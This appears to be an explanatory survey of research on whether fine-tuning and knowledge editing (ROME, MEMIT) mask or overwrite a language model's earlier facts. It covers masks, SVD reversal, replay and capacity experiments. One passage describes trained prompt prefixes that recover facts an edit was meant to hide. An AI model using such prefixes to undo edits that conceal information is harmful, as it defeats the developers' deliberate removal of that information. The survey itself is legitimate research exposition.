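A transformer, unlike this matrix, can have more than one pathway to a fact. Suppose that a second pathway also supplies the capital of France and that training does not touch it. It still writes (1, 0), while the trained pathway now writes (0, 1.5). The residual stream adds them:

(1, 0) + (0, 1.5) = (1, 1.5)

Rome has the higher score. If a researcher silences the trained pathway, the total falls to (1, 0) and Paris again has the higher score. Silencing the single matrix W′ would leave (0, 0), a tie between the two cities.

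If the trained pathway wrote (0, 2), the total would be (1, 2), and softmax would give Rome a 73% probability, the same as it gives Rome for the (0, 1) that W′ produces. So we cannot tell from the output alone whether training masked the old answer or overwrote it.

Which of these happens depends on how evenly training spreads its changes. Suppose instead that both pathways start at (1, 0) and that training can alter both. The smallest joint change that brings the total to (0, 1) leaves each pathway writing (0, 0.5), so silencing either one still leaves Rome ahead. Masking requires an uneven change, with one pathway moving far enough to outweigh another that stays much the same. An edit to a single layer, such as ROME, is uneven by design. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the layers by differing amounts, so the toy example is not enough to predict which outcome a real model will show.

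### Models that hold two answers at once

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for separate pathways by teaching models two answers to the same question. They generated short biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave half of them a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They then continued pre-training four models, with 1.2 to 4 billion weights, on all the biographies. For comparison, they trained a clean copy of each model on only one biography per person.

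The models learned both answers about equally well. GPT-2 XL gave them average probabilities of 43% and 41%, while its clean copy gave the single answer 66%. When the researchers worded each question in five different ways, GPT-2 XL gave each answer at least once for 49% of the people with conflicting biographies, and the other three models did so for 65% to 69%. Contradictory facts can therefore coexist in the weights, and the wording of the prompt can affect which one the model gives. However, the models saw both biographies in the same training run, so the result does not show that two answers will coexist when one is learned after the other.

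To find where the conflict arises, Pham and colleagues converted the residual stream into token probabilities at each layer and measured how uncertain the prediction was. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty fell together in the conflicted model and its clean copy until about layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling in the clean copy but rose in the conflicted model. The other models behaved similarly, and the researchers conclude that conflicts arise in the last few layers. But the two answers may well be present in earlier layers, where this conversion is less reliable.

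The researchers then tried to switch a model's answer from the second biography's to the first's. One method replaced the output of an attention layer with the corresponding output from the clean copy. Replacing the most influential layer switched the answer in 21% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% to 67% for the other models. This is weak evidence that the conflicted model still held the first answer, because the replacement came from a model that had learned only that answer.

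Two other methods used only the conflicted model. For each person, Pham and colleagues found the 30 attention heads that contributed most to each answer and excluded those that contributed strongly to both, which left about 7 to 14 specialised heads on average. One method silenced the specialised heads behind the second answer, and the other amplified those behind the first fivefold. They repeated the experiment with facts about real subjects, where an altered text contradicted the original one. The table gives the share of second answers that switched to the first.

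| Model | Silencing, invented people | Silencing, real subjects | Amplifying, invented people | Amplifying, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 67% | 41% | 98% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84% | 41% | 99% | 73% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99% | 51% | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 20% | 97% | 56% |

For the invented people, the silencing results closely match the two-pathway example: when the researchers switched off what supported one answer, the model gave the other. The match is much looser for real subjects. Pham and colleagues point out that the pre-training data had already mentioned these subjects and answers in uncontrolled ways, and they found fewer heads that served only one answer. A fact that appeared in many different training texts may not have its own pathway that a researcher can switch off cleanly.

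The researchers also looked for a set of attention heads that resolves conflicts in general. They replaced the outputs of heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicting cases. Depending on the model, this switched 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real subjects. Because the effect was modest, they infer that separate circuits retrieve the competing answers and that the model gives the answer with the stronger signal. The search was fairly coarse, and the interventions covered only attention heads, so the contribution of the MLP layers is still unknown.

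A model that learned two answers at different times might also be able to distinguish the newer one. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six batches of facts in sequence, each about different people under made-up names. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors, and it distinguished names in the first batch from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy. After 30 further passes through all six batches mixed, the accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to erase a distinction that does not interfere with the training objective. The same reasoning could apply to an old answer that a new one already outweighs. But none of the batches contradicted another, so the experiment does not show that models use the order of learning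 to choose between answers.

### When the contradiction comes later

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested contradictory training on eight models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. Once a model had learned a fact, they rewrote all ten training sentences about it to give a different answer and continued training on the new sentences alone.

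On open questions, the models switched to the new answer and practically stopped giving the old one, but they still confirmed the old answer when asked yes-or-no questions, and confirmed the new one too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and do not find it surprising, because the new sentences never state that the old answer is wrong. In the linear memory, a yes-or-no question that names the old answer may produce a key that overlaps little with those that training changed.

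The clearest sign of a surviving memory would be that a model accepts the old answer but rejects one it never learned. Confirming both the old and new answers is weaker evidence, because a model that tended to agree with any suggestion would do the same. Davidson and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, asking whether a song had held a certain rank on the Billboard Hot 100 music chart in a certain week. The song was always wrong, but the models were less likely to reject it if it had held that rank in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. This is only loosely comparable to a correction, because the songs from neighbouring weeks did hold the rank in their own weeks, so the models may have confused the dates without keeping an outdated belief.

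The same researchers also trained models on unrelated facts after the original ones. Accuracy on open questions collapsed, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Recognition therefore seems to hold up better than recall whether the later facts are unrelated or contradictory. Testing only with open questions can overstate how much a model has lost.

Davidson and colleagues replaced invented facts that they had recently taught. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) contradicted facts that a model already knew from pre-training. They took 2,000 facts about capitals, mothers, authors, places of education and categories, and replaced each answer with a false one, so that the capital of Germany became Paris. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on these in two phases. In the first, the model memorised each pair with a meaningless placeholder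 for the relation, as in "Germany [X] Paris". In the second, it learned from ordinary questions what the placeholder meant. They then tested each fact with ten wordings not used in training.

Before this training, the model knew 30% of the facts by the study's test. Afterwards, it responded to those facts in four ways:

- It gave only the false answer for 29.1%.
- It gave both answers for 37.2%.
- It gave only the original answer for 12.2%.
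- It gave neither for 21.4%.

After training, the original answer still appeared for about half of the known facts, and the false one for about two-thirds. Among the facts that the model had not known, the true answer appeared for only 7.1%. The training never supplied the true answers, so this group gives a baseline for lucky guesses. It suggests that most of the original answers in the known group came from what the model had learned earlier. Earlier knowledge does not seem to have blocked the new answers, since the false answer appeared somewhat less often for the unknown facts (55.6%) than for the known ones.

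The overwriting was partial, and the "neither" group shows that a model can stop giving the old answer without adopting the new one. Training can make the old answer less likely without making the new one likely enough to replace it, so a third answer becomes the most likely. Wu and colleagues did not try to recover the missing answers, so their figures measure how often the old answer stopped appearing but can't establish how often training removed it.

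The placeholder may have protected some of the old answers. In the linear memory, a new answer replaces an old one completely only if training uses the old fact's own key. "Germany [X]" probably produces a different key from "What is the capital of Germany?", which would leave part of the old link in place. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues gives this some support. When a model memorised invented facts through an ordinary sentence instead of a placeholder, and was then trained on a different wording, it lost much of its ability to answer with the original sentence. Training on plain statements such as "The capital of Germany is Paris" might overwrite more than the two-phase method did.

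## The view that the old fact is only masked

On the masking view, contradictory training changes which stored answer a model gives but rarely alters what is stored. A model trained to say that the capital of Germany is Paris would still store "Berlin" but would score "Paris" higher. This is plausible because training does not reward erasing an old answer and a large model has room for both. To show that the old answer survives, researchers have to recover it.

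### Forgetting as a wrong guess about the task

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a fine-tuned model may keep its old abilities but misjudge which task a prompt calls for. According to the summary that O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues give in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), fine-tuning skews this judgement towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. One way to write the idea is as a sum over the possible tasks t:

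P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(t | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, t)

Suppose a model would answer "Berlin" if it treated a question as ordinary geography and "Paris" if it treated the question as an item from its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning might raise the probability of the second reading from 1% to 90%. The model would then be more likely to answer "Paris", even though its knowledge of geography had not changed.

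If fine-tuning only masks an old ability, the ability should return when the prompt looks less like the fine-tuning data, and Kotha and colleagues found that it did. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who restored performance on earlier tasks by adding part of a worked explanation, or even a meaningless suffix, to the prompt.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on English and French passages and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth training step. Until about that step, it could still distinguish coherent French sentences from scrambled ones internally, and it recovered French at once when the researchers returned French text to the training data. After that it relearned French much less easily, so masking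 may be only an early stage. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models Kotha and colleagues studied were still in that stage.

The account explains the loss of a language better than it explains a contradicted fact. A French passage shows that more French should follow, but the question "What is the capital of Germany?" barely shows whether the old answer or the new one is wanted. Researchers who study facts have instead looked inside the model for whatever suppresses the old answer.

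### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov and colleagues made the most detailed case that the old facts survive editing. They studied ROME and a successor, MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Their facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false replacements. They reasoned that if edits to quite different facts all depend on the same few weights, switching off the weights found using some edits should also undo other edits.

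For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits, which gave 3,000 altered copies of one weight matrix. They then trained a single mask K, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the matrix, to work with all the copies. If Ŵ is an edited matrix, the masked model computes with Ŵ ⊙ K, where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. A zero switches off a weight completely, including whatever value it had before the edit. Training adjusted only the mask, and in slightly simplified form it minimised

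L = βD + max(0, s − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log P(old) − log P(new)])

- D measures how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the unedited model, and β sets how much this counts.
- s is the share of weights that the mask switches off. The second term penalises any share above 10%.
- The third term reaches zero only when the old answer is at least e³, or about 20, times as likely as the new one.

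Holmov and colleagues tested the mask on 1,700 other edits from the same ten relations, such as a person's native language. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts into a model at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer alone, and tested it on a model with 1,000 different edits. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The table shows how the masks affected the test edits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

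| Method and model | Weights switched off in the masked layer | Old answer preferred to new | Same top answer as before the edit | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
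| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The masks restored the unedited model's top answer for 60% to 78% of the test edits. This is a stricter test than whether the old answer became more likely than the new one, which a mask could achieve just by making the new one less likely. On ten relations not used in their training, the ROME masks made the old answer more likely than the new one again in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama 3.2.

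The masks mostly did little harm to the models' general ability, and sometimes they repaired it. ROME had made GPT-2 XL much worse at predicting text, and the mask undid most of the damage. In one extreme case, an edit had raised perplexity to about 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55. The worst result was for MEMIT on Llama 3.2, where the mask raised perplexity by a further 16%.

The masks worked without simply cancelling the largest changes. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights that the mask switched off were among those that ROME had changed most, and the average change to the switched-off weights was about a tenth of the average for the whole matrix. Switching off the most heavily changed weights also worked, reversing over 90% of edits, but it meant switching off 30% of the matrix and required a copy of the original weights for comparison.

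### How an edit might suppress the old answer

To find out why so few weights matter, Holmov and colleagues then split the residual stream into what each attention and MLP layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited by ROME contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the original one (4.55 against 0.13), and the attention layers after it also contributed far more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21.

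This makes the model unnaturally confident. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, but after ROME it gave the new ones 0.87. The MLP layers after the edit contributed much as they had before. With the mask in place, the extra attention contributions disappeared and the MLP contributions again stayed close to those of the unedited model.

The researchers conclude from this that an edit writes an exaggerated signal into the residual stream, later attention layers pick it up too strongly, and the old fact never reaches the output. They call this "overattention". The name goes slightly beyond the measurements, which show how much the attention layers add to the answer's score but not which words they attend to. The split also relies on the same approximate token scores as the earlier work on recall.

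Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with drops for every type of relation. They infer that the masked weights are necessary for editing, which is too strong as a general claim because more than a third of edits still succeeded without them. Switching off a random tenth of the matrix might also make editing harder, so a comparison with random masks would help. Still, the drop shows that the mask affects whether new edits succeed as well as whether existing ones persist.

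### Reversing edits without knowing the old answers

The mask's training used the old answers, which raises the question of whether a mask could have learned to supply some of them. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, had already reversed edits by a calculation that involves no training and no information about the facts. It uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

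Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is a number that sets the size of its term, and each u and v is a vector of length one. A ROME update is also a rank-one matrix, and a large one, so it should account for much of the first few terms. Youssef and colleagues deleted those terms and ran the model with the remaining terms.

In GPT-2 XL, the first term pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Deleting that term alone restored the model's original next token for 87% of 310 edits, and deleting eleven terms restored it for 94%. The best results were 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 and 62% for Qwen2.5, where the update was spread over more terms.

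Once the first term is removed, the matrix returns zero for any input that points along v₁, so the restored answer must come from the other terms or from other layers. Unlike subtracting a saved update, this calculation needs only the edited matrix.

Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. In Llama 3, after 15 terms were deleted, about 80% of the edits returned to the original token, 6% still gave the new one, and roughly one in seven gave neither. The deleted terms also held some of the model's earlier content, so the method may have damaged some old answers. The test compared only the next token, so a match did not guarantee the same full answer. For example, the model originally completed a prompt about the athlete Tim Tebow with "for the New York Mets", but after the deletion it answered "for the New York Jets", which begins with the same token.

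If edits only mask older knowledge, it should also be possible to remove one edit and leave the rest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (September 2026). They kept the largest terms of the edited matrix but multiplied every entry of those terms' u and v vectors by a trainable number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers on the facts they wanted to reverse, using the output of the cruder deletion method as the target, so they did not need the original model.

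In one experiment, researchers made 100 edits to a model and then reversed 50 of them together. With ROME edits to CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, the reversal raised the model's agreement with the unedited model on the 50 reversed facts from 21% to 96%. For 74% of the other 50 edits, the model still gave the same next token as the fully edited model. For Llama 3, the corresponding figures after the reversal were 76% and 84%. Edits can therefore be separated to a large extent, even when they share a matrix. Reversing one edit at a time generally disturbed the others less.

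MEMIT edits were harder to separate. In Llama 3, the method restored 59% of the selected facts and preserved 55% of the other edits. Jiang and colleagues think this is because MEMIT spreads its signal over several layers. They also point out that the method requires knowing in advance which facts were edited, and that its result can only be as good as the crude reversal it uses as a target.

### Recovering edited facts through the prompt

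All these methods change the weights to show what the weights contain. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (November 2026), Baser, Yeo and colleagues recovered edited facts without changing the weights. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors to go in front of a question, in the same form as the vectors the model makes from ordinary words. They trained a single prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others.

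Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the unedited model's top answer for 80% of the test facts. The shared mask restored 73% in the same comparison. A prefix trained on one editing method also worked on the others, with average recovery between 74% and 83%. Baser and colleagues then searched for a prefix of ordinary text and recovered 49%. Finding such a text requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can type it in afterwards, so an edit meant to hide a fact might fail even where users can only prompt the model.

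The prefix weakened the edit's effect without changing the edited weights. An edit adds ΔW to a matrix, so its effect on a key k is ΔWk. The prefix changed the keys, which reduced the total size of this effect by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The old answer then gained probability through the later layers, much as it does in an unedited model. However, the effect shrank by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so this weakening alone does not explain the recovery.

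The same prefixes also helped unedited models, raising their average accuracy on factual questions from 36% to 55%, as judged by another language model. The prefixes may therefore work partly by improving recall in general, which makes the 80% figure a less clear measure of how many facts the edits had masked.

### Twenty facts written one after another

O'Neill and colleagues used ordinary training methods rather than editing, which is an unusual way to change a model. In July 2026 they reported teaching twenty invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One fact was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." Most of the facts went against general knowledge, in this case that metals melt when heated. The later facts did not contradict the earlier ones, so the experiment measures interference between the twenty facts.

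In the main version, the researchers trained a LoRA update for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. They compared repeated training, which used the same statement in two fixed formats, with varied training, which used 24 different examples for each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and short scenarios that showed a consequence of the fact.

The test questions were new to the model. Some tested recall of the fact, and others required the model to use it. For example, one question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. It would not, because the cold would melt it. Strict grading accepted only the conclusion the question required, while lenient grading also accepted a correct statement of the fact. After training on a single fact, models with repeated training scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher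 under lenient grading than under strict grading, because they could often state the fact but not apply it. With varied training, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

After training on all twenty facts, the models differed much more. By the strict standard, models with repeated training answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly, compared with 46% for models with varied training. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

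To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied the training for the first fact and the later ten separately. They repeated this with 24 different first facts.

| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Accuracy on the first fact depended almost entirely on how the model learned the later ones. Varied training for the later facts raised it by about 38 points, while varied training for the first fact made no clear difference. This fits the masking view if a model trained on repeated statements learns to give the latest fact in reply to almost any question. The wrong answers support that reading. For facts on which the model got every question wrong after repeated training, 69% of the 327 wrong answers contained content from a fact it had learned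 later.

The researchers then looked for traces of the failed facts. They took one standard statement of each fact and measured its log-probability ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. They calculated how much of the original gain remained:

share remaining = (ℓ_now − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_learned − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ_before comes from the original model and ℓ_learned from the model just after it learned the fact. If learning raised ℓ from −40 to −10 and it later fell to −19.3, 69% of the gain would remain. That was the median for the 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, counting each fact in each of the three training runs as a separate case. With varied training, this happened in only three cases.

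O'Neill and colleagues are cautious about these results. Repeated training changed the weights more than varied training did, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so variety may not be the whole explanation. Even varied training lowered the model's average score on a set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%, and its ability to use a new fact supplied in the prompt from 83% to 74%. Some of the forgotten facts may therefore reflect a general decline. The researchers also did not run a recovery test, and they describe their evidence for lost access as indirect.

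### Are ROME and MEMIT special cases?

A critic could accept every result on editing and still reject the masking view. ROME changes only one matrix, so any copy of the old fact elsewhere survives, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this family of methods. The recovery prompts do not settle whether the masking view is right either, because all five editing methods in that study build on the same calculation as MEMIT.

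In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested other ways of changing a fact. They put extra text before the questions they asked edited models. For instance, a model edited to name a new US president would first read "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Llama 3 then often went back to its old answer. When the extra text was a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article, Llama 3 gave the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME, 49% after a constrained form of fine-tuning, and 35% after MEND, which uses a second network to work out the weight changes.

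This is weak evidence that old answers can survive fine-tuning too. The added text contains the old answer, so a model could copy it from the prompt without having retained it. Xie and colleagues also built the test from cases that had already shown this kind of relapse, so the percentages do not estimate how often relapse happens in general.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) report a cleaner result in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pre-trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

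To test which facts the model retained, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Learning one invented person's birthday does not help a model guess another's, so the retraining could not supply the missing answers. Retraining restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100% when applied after the first 150 steps of the new task, and to 96% when applied at the end. The model had kept almost all the facts but lost the ability to produce them when asked. Zheng and colleagues call this a loss of "task alignment", which is close to what Kotha and colleagues had proposed a year earlier.

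Masking therefore also occurs outside ROME and MEMIT. But this was interference again, because the facts about the new people did not contradict those about the old ones. The best evidence so far on direct contradiction through ordinary training comes from Wu and colleagues. Qwen2.5 still gave its original answer for about half of the facts they had contradicted, and they did not try to recover the other half. The masking view is strongest for edits and interference, and remains partly an extrapolation for direct contradiction by fine-tuning.

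### Is a surviving trace a usable fact?

The log-probability evidence is open to a different objection. A model may assign the sentence about Zorvathine a higher probability than it once did and still be unable to answer any question about it. The increase might even come from the sentence's style rather than the fact, since training on nineteen other statements in the same format may make every sentence of that kind more likely. Tracking the probability of similar statements that the model had never learned would show how much of the 69% to discount.

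Even if part of the gain does belong to the fact, someone who wants a model to answer questions about Zorvathine has lost the fact for practical purposes. But a partly surviving trace could make relearning faster, which is a concern for anyone who wants the fact deleted. O'Neill and colleagues could test this by comparing how many training steps a model needs to relearn a failed fact and to learn a new one.

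Models that have had no contradictory training also often fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the leading models have stored nearly all the facts tested, yet fail to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answer directly and 11% or 12% when they reason first. A wrong direct answer is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing. O'Neill and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off, so written reasoning might have recovered some of the facts that the model got wrong on every question.

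## The view that old knowledge is overwritten

A model stores everything it learns in the same fixed number of weights. The overwriting view holds that new content must therefore sometimes replace old content, and that no recovery test could then bring it back. Replacement could happen because the model has no room left, or because training changes weights that other facts depend on, even though there is room elsewhere. Lack of room would mainly affect small or heavily trained models, while changes to shared weights could damage old knowledge in a model of any size.

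### A model with no room left

Marek and colleagues studied the effect of limited room in very small models, which a manageable amount of text can fill. Their main example had 6 million weights. At 2 to 4 bits per weight, the range that earlier memorisation experiments suggest, its capacity would be

6 million × 2 to 4 bits = 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes

Researchers pre-trained one copy of a language model on 20 tokens per weight (120 million tokens) and another on 17,000 tokens per weight (about 100 billion). The lower figure is a common guideline for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They then fine-tuned both copies on Spanish, penalizing changes to the models' existing predictions. The lightly trained copy got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained copy could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, and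 the strength of the penalty determined the trade-off between the two.

The researchers also trained models of this size on different mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. Models trained on more Spanish had a lower loss on Spanish and a higher loss on English, and no mixture gave a low loss on both. These models saw both languages throughout training, so later training cannot have masked either one, and gradient descent could not find values for the 6 million weights that handled both languages well.

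The amount of training text is only a rough guide to how full a model is. Even at only one bit of new information per token, the smaller training set would contain 120 million bits, at least five times the model's capacity. But a model mostly stores regularities in its training text, not the text itself, and the lightly trained copy apparently still had room for more of them. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they judged capacity by proxies, such as model size and pre-training loss, and did not measure the stored information directly.

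Their other comparisons support the same conclusion. A model with 6 million weights forgot more during fine-tuning when they pre-trained it for longer. Among models of different sizes trained to the same pre-training loss, the larger ones forgot less. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach a target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal of English.

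### Replay from the model's own text

Developers often prevent forgetting by replay, which mixes old training data with the new. Outsiders rarely have a model's pre-training data, so Marek and colleagues used text that the model generated itself. They froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, let it write freely, and then trained the model to minimise

L = L_new + λ × average of Σ_y p_old(y) log[p_old(y) / p_new(y)]

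- L_new is the ordinary loss on the new text.
- p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the model in training give to token y at some position in the generated text. The average runs over these positions.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the frozen copy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the model in training still gives them the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. If it has drifted to 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37.

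Replaying self-generated text nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity. A model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. It completely lost each earlier task without replay, but kept them all when it replayed its own text. In the model of 205 million weights that learned mathematical text, replaying generated text worked about as well as replaying real pre-training data. When the researchers used the method while teaching Llama-3.2-1B, a released chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, the model's average score on three general benchmarks hardly fell.

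The success of replay supports the overwriting view but also limits it. If a penalty can prevent forgetting without greatly impairing new learning, the model had enough capacity for both old and new knowledge, so a lack of capacity cannot explain what it forgets without the penalty. Most forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning may happen because nothing in the loss depends on the old data. That forgetting could still be overwriting, but it would be avoidable.

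Replay may also protect only what it covers. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes further training of Gemma-2-9B on facts whose answers change over time, such as who coached Tottenham Hotspur in a given year. Replay preserved the past answers it included. For similar facts that it left out, the model lost about 25% of the past answers it had originally got right, although its accuracy on facts from other sources did not drop. Text that a model generates freely will seldom mention any particular obscure fact, so replaying that text might leave many such facts unprotected. If the generated text keeps repeating an answer that a developer wants to correct, replay will work against the correction.

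### Do large models run out of room?

Some released models are as heavily trained for their size as the saturated one. Marek and colleagues note that developers have trained small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. The largest models are trained on far fewer tokens per weight. A model with a trillion weights would need 17 quadrillion tokens to match the saturated model's ratio of 17,000, hundreds of times more than the tens of trillions in a large training set today.

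Between these extremes, forgetting that looks like a lack of capacity can have another cause. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that with longer pre-training, OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, kept improving but performed worse after fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the model becoming more sensitive to any change in its weights, so that the same fine-tuning does more damage.

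Replay could help distinguish the two explanations because it rewards a model for keeping its old abilities during new training. A sensitive model with spare capacity should then be able to keep them, whereas a full model should still have to give something up. The 6-million-weight model had to do so even with replay, which favours the capacity explanation for that model. The same test on OLMo-1B would show whether sensitivity is enough to explain what it lost.

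In the largest models, limited storage capacity also seems to cause fewer errors than failed recall. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, failures to recall a stored fact accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. But this figure covers only the facts in one test, and any shortage of capacity may mainly affect more obscure facts.

### Contradictory and new facts in GPT-2

If large models have room to spare, the overwriting view depends on shared weights. The most striking evidence comes from Clemente and colleagues, who taught a model 2,000 facts like "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French", and then 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing. They then trained it on statements contradicting the 1,000 facts. At each stage they tested the model on the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the later ones.

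After training on the 1,000 new facts, GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, still recalled about 93% of the original 2,000. After training on 1,000 contradictions, it recalled 18%. The contradictions came one training stage later, but an extra stage had previously lowered recall by only a few points. Fewer contradictions did just as much harm. The model recalled 24% of the original facts after 100 contradictions and 11% after only ten. The paper's summary reports that 10 to 100 contradictory facts damaged up to 80% of unrelated knowledge.

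Limited capacity cannot explain this. Ten short facts take up a few hundred bits at most, in a model that can hold hundreds of millions, yet learning them made the model lose most of 2,000 other facts. The damage also did not grow steadily with the number of contradictions, as it should if each new fact pushed out old ones. The result with ten facts may partly reflect intensive training on a tiny set of sentences, since the comparison with new facts used 1,000 of them. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, repeated training on single statements made a model answer questions about earlier facts with later ones.

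The larger models showed the same broad pattern. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J both lost much of their unrelated knowledge after 1,000 contradictions. New facts that contradicted nothing did little harm to GPT-2 XL, although 2,000 facts are only a small sample of its knowledge.

Clemente and colleagues also found that a simple classifier can use a model's internal activity and gradients to label a fact as familiar, new or contradictory. It was about 95% accurate in a pre-trained model. A developer could use such a classifier to find contradictions in a training set before they do damage.

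### Keeping updates to little-used neurons

If contradictions do damage by changing weights that other facts need, changing only weights that few facts use might avoid it. Clemente and colleagues tried this with neurons, meaning single outputs of a weight matrix together with the weights that produce them. While the model learned the original 2,000 facts, they added up the gradients at each neuron. They called neurons with large totals "stubborn" and those with small totals "plastic". They then trained the model on later facts, updating only a chosen set of neurons.

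When the new facts contradicted nothing the model had learned, training only little-used neurons kept accuracy on the original facts above 98%, compared with 93% when every neuron could change, although the model needed more of these neurons to learn the new facts. Training a random set of neurons preserved the original facts about as well.

The protection disappeared as the number of contradictory facts grew. The table gives results for GPT-2 small with 20,000 trainable neurons. Each cell shows the share of the original, unrelated facts that the model still recalled, followed by the share of contradictory facts that it learned.

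| Neurons allowed to change | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 18% / 99% |
| Little-used | 74% / 75% | 32% / 59% | 8% / 100% |
| Heavily used | 45% / 100% | 44% / 100% | 19% / 99% |
| Random | 69% / 94% | 47% / 87% | 24% / 100% |

With 1,000 contradictions, the model recalled less of its original knowledge when only little-used neurons were trained than with any other choice of neurons. Clemente and colleagues conclude that contradictions are destructive wherever a model stores them. But this result is hard to explain as overwriting. By this definition, GPT-2 small has about 83,000 neurons, so roughly three-quarters of them, including the most heavily used, kept their original weights. If the original facts depended mainly on those neurons, most of the weights storing them were unchanged when recall fell to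 8%. The little-used neurons may have had to change a great deal to overturn confident answers, and their output may then have masked other facts in the residual stream.

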